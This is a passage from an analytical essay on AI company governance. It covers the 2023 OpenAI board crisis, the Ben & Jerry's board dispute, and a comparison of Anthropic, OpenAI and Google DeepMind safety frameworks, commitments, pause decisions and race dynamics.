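On Sunday the board stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

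The board gave in on Wednesday, November 22, and Altman returned as chief executive. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept a seat. Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined the new board.

### What came out afterwards

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had fired him over a loss of trust rather than concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm criticised the directors for acting hastily, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

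Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so outsiders have some reason to be cautious about the review. But Sutskever agreed with the criticism of the process. He testified that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters, and that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

More evidence emerged in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. In recorded testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described resistance to oversight and repeated crises that stemmed from Altman's behavior. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, reported testimony from the same day that others at the company had picked up the habit of lying.

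Murati similarly testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whom to believe.

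WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety may matter less than it seems to. Part-time directors know little about a model's safety except what managers tell them. If they can't believe the chief executive, they can't oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, made a similar point at the trial. He said that if Altman had skipped a safety review and misled people about it, the board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe.

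### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben & Jerry's had sold ice cream and promoted progressive politics since the late 1970s. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed on an unusual board of eleven directors. Unilever chose two, and the other nine were independent and chose their own successors.

Unilever appointed the chief executive and was primarily responsible for finance and operations. The board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity. Van den Hoek (2025) points out in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that the agreement had no guidelines for settling conflicts between the two sides and no provision for changing the structure later.

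For two decades the board and Unilever settled their conflicts in private. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open.

In 2019 a committee began investigating the human rights implications of selling ice cream in the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967. The board asked managers in July 2020 for a plan to end sales in Israeli settlements there. But Israeli law barred the company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, from refusing to serve the settlements while selling in Israel.

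On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the occupied territory by letting Zinger's license expire at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, directed that the announcement include a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to that promise and told NBC that it did not reflect the board's position.

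Fried and Reiter say the mission did not cover this, because the agreed priorities concerned matters such as sustainable farming, and the company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan". But the mission statement that van den Hoek quotes also commits the company to fighting injustice in "international communities" and supporting nonviolent ways to achieve peace, so both the directors and Unilever could find support in the text.

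More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least half a dozen told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Unilever also faced lawsuits in the United States and Israel, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz urged its chief executive to end the boycott.

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by transferring the Israeli business to him, along with the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. This let him sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements indefinitely. The board sued Unilever, settled that December and sued again in 2024.

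Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's board that disqualified its chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026 only Magnum's two appointees were left, and the former directors were asking a court to let them challenge the changes.

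### The theory that guardians do too little

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a clean company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to make it dirtier and more profitable offers $110. Someone with 100 shares might happily give up the extra $1,000 to prevent the pollution. But 100 shares will almost never decide whether the bid succeeds, so refusing would probably achieve nothing. Most shareholders therefore sell. Directors who expect this make the company dirtier themselves, to keep the share price high enough to deter the bidder.

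Mission guardians protect against such bids because shareholders can't sell control they don't have. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the pressure then comes from scarce researchers and the large technology companies that supply computing power. AI companies depend heavily on both groups and give them a stake in future profits. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". It cites Altman's reinstatement by Microsoft and irreplaceable employees as a sign that OpenAI had already drifted.

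Other scholars reach similar conclusions. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, wrote soon after the crisis that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" when a company needs so much cash. Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir call the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic", because such directors usually have neither shareholders nor money behind them. (Fried and Reiter quote both, and agree that guardians may do too little.)

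Staff shares certainly gave OpenAI's employees a reason to sign the letter. When the board dismissed Altman, Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Take an employee who hoped to sell $1 million of shares and thought the dismissal had cut the chance of the sale from 95% to 30%:

(0.95 − 0.30) × $1,000,000 = $650,000

The board's decision cost this employee an expected $650,000, and the board had offered no evidence that the decision was necessary. Leaving would also have been fairly easy, since Microsoft publicly offered OpenAI's staff jobs at matching pay.

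But some people signed for reasons other than money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, also signed. She testified that she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft if Altman didn't return, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety, according to a news report on the website SarkariForms. Others may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because all their colleagues had. The letter alone doesn't show how much the shares influenced the people who signed it.

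The theory also explains the directors' behavior less well than the outcome. Guardians who do too little would be expected to give way quietly, but these four dismissed a popular chief executive just before a large share sale. They were willing to act but couldn't make the decision last. Staff shares explain even less at Ben & Jerry's, where the independent directors fought the owner, Unilever, for more than four years and lost mainly because it controlled the assets.

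The independent board's directors had been choosing their own successors for 25 years by the spring of 2025. Van den Hoek thought the board had proved "surprisingly resilient" and more useful than the promises elsewhere in the merger agreement. That view was reasonable at the time, but Magnum pushed the directors out within a year.

The most serious cases of boards doing too little may never become public, because outsiders cannot study a case in which a board saw good evidence against a chief executive and decided to keep quiet.

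### The theory that guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter believe that both boards caused "double trouble": they harmed or endangered investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They suspect that ordinary directors, whom investors could have replaced, would have avoided both crises. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

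The harm to investors is unclear. OpenAI's investors had a frightening few days, but the employee share sale went ahead, and two years later the company was worth about $500 billion.

Unilever's shares fell by 8% in the first week, according to Gioino, who puts the loss of market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But in the week of the announcement Unilever also warned that rising commodity prices would reduce its profit margins, and in January 2022 it upset investors by trying to buy a large part of the drug maker GSK. The pension funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings, less than 1% of a company then worth about $150 billion. The boycott presumably cost Unilever something, but nobody has separated that cost from its other losses.

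The claim that the directors defeated their own missions is stronger at Ben & Jerry's. Before the announcement, Zinger needed the company's consent to renew his license, and afterwards he didn't. Still, the directors got something. Ben & Jerry's no longer profited from the sales they objected to. In the later settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups and, after an amendment, $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or otherwise support the farmers. (The directors' second lawsuit accused Unilever of breaking these promises.)

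Fried told Gioino that Altman is still at OpenAI, while the directors who cared about safety are gone and leading researchers who worried about it have left. But Altman would still have been there if the board had done nothing. The board's action led to the loss of three directors, and of the researchers if the crisis drove them away. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway. Sutskever left six months after the crisis and testified that he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better, and Murati stayed for ten months.

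### Structure or preparation

Only three companies have had guardians of this kind, and they differ a good deal. Counting Ben & Jerry's up to 2021, OpenAI from 2019 and Anthropic from 2023, they had two public crises in about 32 combined years, or one every 16 years. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

OpenAI's investors had no formal way to remove the guardians, which Fried and Reiter consider a weakness. Yet investors, staff and Microsoft reversed the board's decision in five days. A formal investor failsafe like Anthropic's could hardly have worked faster. This is some evidence that OpenAI's guardians were less insulated than one would expect from their legal powers, which better fits the "too little" theory.

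The two theories also lead to the same prediction about OpenAI's near future. Fried and Reiter doubt that its present directors will do anything drastic soon, because engineers could take an abandoned project to another company and rivals have caught up. They think these directors may well be tempted to put profit or growth first. Their worry that guardians will do too much is about future directors.

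Poor preparation explains much of what happened in 2023, without the need for either theory. The directors had a long memo that nobody had properly checked and a successor who changed sides within three days. A better-prepared board might still have lost once Microsoft offered to hire the staff, but it would have given them a reason to hesitate.

### A procedure for directors

A board that is thinking of dismissing a chief executive, or of making an equally disruptive decision, can do most of the work beforehand. OpenAI's directors left something out at every step, while those at Ben & Jerry's had done their research but not much else:

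| Step | OpenAI, 2023 | Ben & Jerry's, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Gather written evidence | Partly done: a long memo, mostly from one source | Done: a committee had looked into the question since 2019 |
| Take independent advice | Missing: no full inquiry before the decision | Missing or ignored: the plan ran into Israeli law and Unilever's powers |
| Line up a successor | Missing: Murati had not committed herself to the decision | Missing: no other distributor was ready |
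| Plan for staff shares and investors | Missing | Missing for investors; staff shares were not an issue |
| Explain the decision in public | Missing: an accusation without examples | Failed: the company and its board contradicted each other |

Directors should hear evidence directly from several people. Sutskever suggested in his memo that the board talk to particular colleagues, but he didn't know whether anyone had. The chief executive should also get a chance to answer. But a chief executive who knows about an inquiry can lobby against it, which is why Sutskever wanted secrecy. One compromise is to put the chief executive on paid leave while an outside law firm investigates. WilmerHale's investigation after the crisis took about three months, and a narrower one might take a few weeks.

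Independent advice comes from lawyers whom the directors choose themselves and who don't also work for management. The most useful question for these lawyers to answer is how the other side can respond. Ben & Jerry's directors could refuse to renew a license, but Unilever could transfer the business to the licensee. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may not have understood the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about winning. If a founding agreement divides power this way, it should also name an arbitrator. Unilever and the directors later took a dispute over donations to an arbitrator, who decided it in Unilever's favor without another trial.

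Before a board removes a chief executive, it needs a successor who has agreed to defend the decision as well as take the job. During the crisis, Altman texted Murati asking whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026). She had supplied much of the evidence against him, but that didn't mean she wanted to run the company without him. If no insider will accept on those terms, the board learns that its decision is less likely to hold while it can still change course.

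The board's plan for staff shares should start with any upcoming sale of those shares. The board could ask the buyer to commit to the purchase whoever is chief executive, or at least tell staff on the first morning what will happen to their shares. A listed company may have no such sale to protect, but its employees can watch the share price, and the price could sway Anthropic's staff if they had to vote on the trust's choice of directors.

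Investors need different treatment, because they can fund opposition to the board. Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's whole staff, so the board needed its neutrality more than any other outsider's. The board could have briefed Microsoft confidentially the day before and shown it the evidence. That might not have kept Microsoft neutral, but a few minutes' notice gave it strong reason to side with Sam Altman, whom it knew. At Ben & Jerry's, lawyers could have listed the states with anti-boycott laws, and the directors could have asked Unilever beforehand which of its shareholders those laws would force to sell.

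A board should have its public explanation ready before the announcement, with two or three examples that lawyers have checked. Toner gave examples on a podcast in May 2024, six months too late to influence the staff. In the meantime, according to McCauley's testimony, Altman and Brockman had reportedly been phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup". Ben & Jerry's directors were willing to give their reasons, but everyone who ran the company's website reported to a chief executive Unilever had chosen. Directors in that position should agree on the exact wording with the chief executive before they set a date, or be ready to publish it themselves.

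## Making voluntary commitments and keeping them

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. If a company has publicly promised to delay models of a certain kind, its board will find it easier to delay a profitable one, since staff and investors will at least have had some warning.

The most detailed voluntary commitments are safety frameworks, in which a company publishes the tests and safeguards that a model needs before further training or release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve. (Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but the companies still choose most of what goes into it.)

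### From a promise to a rule

"We will not release a dangerous model" leaves managers free to decide afterwards what "dangerous" means. Suppose a lab wants a rule that would settle the earlier argument about testing a model for two more months. It could write:

1. Trigger: the model breaks into three of ten well-defended test networks without human help.
2. Action: the lab keeps the model from customers until outside testers have spent two months trying to get past its safeguards and failed.
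3. Judge: a safety officer whose pay doesn't depend on sales decides whether the model has reached the trigger and passed the tests.
4. Changes: only the board can change the rule, and only with the mission guardians' consent.
5. Notice: the lab announces any change 90 days before it takes effect.

A board that can change the rule overnight can save $2 billion of profit by doing so as soon as a model reaches the trigger. If the board must give 90 days' notice, changing the rule would take longer than obeying it.

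The trigger is the hardest part of a commitment to write. A fixed test score is easy to check, but a year later the test may measure the wrong thing. Tests can also miss abilities that users discover afterwards, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mostly avoids fixed scores and recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low. This approach adapts better to new evidence but gives more power to whoever judges the argument.

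### Three frameworks compared

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ most in what they require once a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on December 2. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, and ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* summarises its approval process.

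| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI, and automated research. A model reaches the last if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | A "critical capability level" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards |
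| Required action | Publish a risk report every three to six months; delay models only if certain conditions about rivals hold | At High, have safeguards before release. At Critical, halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before broad deployment |
| Who judges the evidence | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases the board and the trust | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends and the company's leaders decide, under the Safety and Security Committee's oversight | An internal governance body |
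| Who may change the rule | The board, after consulting the trust | The company's leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google |
| Notice of changes | None: Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect | None promised | Google publishes each new version |

As written, OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the strictest of these, because it covers development as well as release and applies whether or not OpenAI is ahead of its rivals. But OpenAI may relax its required safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the advisory group's recommendations, and the company itself decides when its safeguards are adequate.

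Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks. This gives the trust a veto it did not have under the 2023 design. The board only has to consult the trustees before removing the veto, but the trustees elect most of the board and could make removal difficult.

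The policy also has some protection against managers who ignore it. Anthropic's staff can report violations anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on those reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but doesn't judge whether its decisions were good.

Google seems to leave the most to internal judgment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, describes the stronger security standard in the April 2026 update as welcome but the new governance section as thin, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

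All three companies therefore decide for themselves whether their own models have reached a threshold. None has a notice period that would stop it from changing a rule when it has a profitable model ready to release.

### Promises without a way to check them

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 53%.

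The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

A zero here means that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept the promise. The White House had not required companies to report their progress in a form that anyone could check. A zero doesn't prove that a company has poor security, since the rubric counts only public evidence and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences.

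In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which was set up to do this work. By May 2024 both had left, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team never got near 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough.

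Even the full 20% would have been less generous than it sounds, because the promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, and OpenAI has bought far more since. If the 2023 amount were 100 units, the team would get 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. Those 5 units would be 1% of the total once the company used 500 units a year.

OpenAI also named no one to measure how much computing power the team used and set no yearly minimum, so it was hard to tell when it had broken the commitment. A better commitment would have promised the team a share of each year's computing power and required OpenAI to publish the amount used at the end of the year.

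### Google's weapons pledge

Google's AI Principles of 2018 were much clearer. After thousands of its employees protested a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, the company listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list, including its rule about weapons. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, the company published version 2.0 of its safety framework, with new rules about dangerous capabilities, on the same day.

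The pledge was weak as a commitment because Google could withdraw it as easily as it had made it. Employees who had joined because of it had no notice and no vote, and the Pentagon deal over Gemini followed 14 months later. This criticism applies even if a democracy's armed forces should have access to the best AI, as someone might reasonably think.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

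In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, it would stop training stronger ones until the safeguards had caught up, whatever its rivals did.

One aim of responsible scaling policies was to make companies work urgently on safety, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023. A company that has said it can't safely train its next model without better security has a strong reason to improve its security.

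Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. Its changelog includes these changes:

| Date | Version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Anthropic could leave up to six months of improvements between full assessments, instead of three. It kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | It dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
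| May 2025 | 2.2 | Its security standard for the more dangerous models no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | It replaced the unconditional promise to pause with conditional ones, and added risk reports and public safety goals |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | The trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff, would see the risk reports in full |

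Some of the looser rules have sensible explanations. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. But it changed the security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it first had to apply it, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a few dishonest employees were unlikely to bring about. That may be right, but a company that revises a standard just before having to meet it will look as though it did so to make compliance easier.

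Version 3.0 made the largest change. Anthropic argued that the risk to the world depends on all developers. If Anthropic paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. For models past the automated research threshold, it now promises to delay as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can already make a strong case that its own models are safe. In any other situation, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

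Anthropic withdrew the old promise before it had to keep it. By its own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

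GovAI is probably right about honesty, because secretly abandoning the promise would have misled people who relied on it. But the original promise was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when pausing was expensive. If a company drops each promise just before it becomes expensive to keep, people can learn from its promises only what it would have done anyway.

The public goals that came with version 3.0 are more modest. Anthropic describes them as targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on October 6, 2026. The goal was specific enough that a failure would have been visible, although Anthropic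 graded the result itself.

### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI had come to this conclusion only the night before. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

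So the framework did have a quick effect. However, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring used about 20% more computing power.

OpenAI's written rule for a Critical model was to "halt further development", but the company slowed down instead. It could defend this by saying that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described the safeguards for releasing it. The rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified such safeguards, so the company could satisfy it largely by writing them down.

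In 2025 OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the framework before any of its models got this far, but it was still rewriting the rules after Astra had come close to the threshold. A company in that position writes its safety standard when it already has a finished or nearly finished model, which is when it has the most to lose from a strict standard.

A framework also needs people to apply it. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

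### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest case of a lab keeping a commitment under pressure is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up the two limits, arguing that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI-enabled surveillance.

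Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of February 27. Amodei publicly refused the day before. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Contractors would have to keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night.

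Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the Pentagon had made under a separate law, and scheduled arguments for May. Both rulings applied only while the cases continued, so neither settled whether the government may punish a supplier for terms of this kind.

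The contract was small, equal to little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation was a much bigger threat, and Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. The dispute also won the company admirers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, though Amodei could not have counted on that when he refused.

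This commitment had several advantages over the ones that failed. It named specific uses, and the limits applied to a contract that neither side could rewrite alone. The Pentagon's public deadline also let everyone see whether Anthropic gave way. But Anthropic's managers wanted to hold out, so neither the trust nor the board had to overrule them.

### The delay of at least six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident had prompted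 the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

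Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

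Both can be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic may lose customers if a product arrives six weeks late. But its researchers keep working in the meantime, so they can use better methods when training starts in January. Its rivals also don't stop. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic applied it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

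Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of a normal schedule.

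Investors didn't seem worried. Reuters reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders would punish a delay of this length.

Anthropic delayed even though no rule required it to. Version 3.4 of its policy required it only to consider pausing. In this instance, a weaker written promise did not lead to weaker behavior, but nothing obliges the company to delay again.

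### Why it is hard to wait alone

Anthropic's reason for giving up the unconditional pause applies to any lab with a close rival. Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a model ready and can either wait two months for more tests or rush it out. The table scores the results for each company, counting both its profit and its mission. A's score comes first:

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
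| A waits | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A rushes | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B waits, A gets 8 by waiting and 10 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by waiting and 4 by rushing. So A gains 2 points by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 4 each, although both would have preferred the 8 they could have had by waiting. (Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.)

This can happen even if A's directors care a great deal about safety, because they can see that waiting alone leaves them with 2 while B's untested model reaches the public anyway. The Pentagon dispute had some of this structure, since Anthropic refused and lost the work, and OpenAI quickly took the contract on its own terms.

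In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract better staff and more customers, so their rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

In the example, a reward of more than 2 points for waiting would make it the better choice whatever the other company does. With a 3-point reward, A would get 11 points for waiting and 10 for rushing if B waits, and 5 for waiting and 4 for rushing if B rushes. But a company earns part of this reward by looking more careful than its rivals, so the reward may shrink once everybody waits. Commercial pressure could also grow faster than the reward. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted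 that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

### What a conditional promise changes

Company A could instead promise to wait as long as B waits, and to rush as soon as B does. If B makes the same promise and each believes the other, neither can expect to get 10 by rushing, because its rival will soon rush too and leave it with 4 instead of 8. Waiting is then the better choice for both, even if each cares only about its own payoff.

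This works only if each company finds out in time when the other has started to rush. Suppose B has a probability *p* of noticing and responding before A has gained its advantage. If A cheats, it gets 4 when B notices and 10 when B doesn't, so on average it gets:

4*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 6*p*

Waiting gives A 8 points, so cheating is worse than waiting only if *p* is greater than one third. A company can easily notice a rival's product launch but not a training run inside the rival's data center, so promises about training are harder to believe than promises about release. Outside inspectors at both companies would raise *p*.

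The companies also need to agree on what counts as waiting. If one company thinks internal use of a new model is harmless and the other thinks it is the most dangerous part, they may honestly accuse each other of cheating. Each also needs some assurance that the other's promise will last. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, with no notice period. If a company had to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing its promise, its rival could safely wait during that time.

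More rivals make all of this harder. Anthropic's second condition requires strong evidence about every competitor that has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold. If there are five of them and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Anthropic no longer has to keep that promise if even one other company is careless. Its other promise, to delay when it has a clear lead, applies only while it has that lead, and Amodei himself estimates that its lead over American rivals is rarely more than a few months.

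OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its requirements won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival. This should slow a race to the bottom, but if two companies each set their standard slightly above the worst competitor's, a third company with no safeguards can greatly lower both standards.

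OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before building more capable AI. It argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It also disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and described the pause as costly. The proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or how a company would pass it, so rivals can't tell what they would be agreeing to. An agreement between competitors to delay products could also raise antitrust problems.

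### Rules that others can use

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist David Karpf doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all. He points out that Amodei was very concerned about the pace of AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He adds that bank inspectors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which voluntary monitors of AI companies cannot do.

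A penalty would solve the problem of the two companies. If a regulator took 3 points from any company that rushed, A would get 7 instead of 10 by rushing while B waited, and 1 instead of 4 if both rushed. Waiting would then be the better choice whatever the other company did. Anthropic's policy is consistent with much of this argument, since it describes outside governance of all the relevant developers as probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice.

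But legislators have to know what to require, and voluntary rules give them something to copy. A nonprofit came up with the safety framework in 2023, and within three years OpenAI (2026) published a document to show how its practices matched legal requirements in California and the European Union. By then, companies had learned which tests were too frequent and which thresholds were too vague to apply. Such mistakes are much easier to correct in a company policy than in a statute.

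Anthropic's 14-day wait may serve the same purpose. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, and Lifland welcomes the shorter wait partly as practice. If engineers can't tell which uses of a model count as improving the next one, it would be better to learn that before Congress votes. Anthropic also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

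A company that helps draft its own regulation will prefer rules it already follows, and perhaps rules its competitors would find expensive. Legislators can guard against this by comparing several companies' frameworks and taking the strictest workable version of each part, such as OpenAI's halt at the Critical threshold and Anthropic's protection for staff who report violations.

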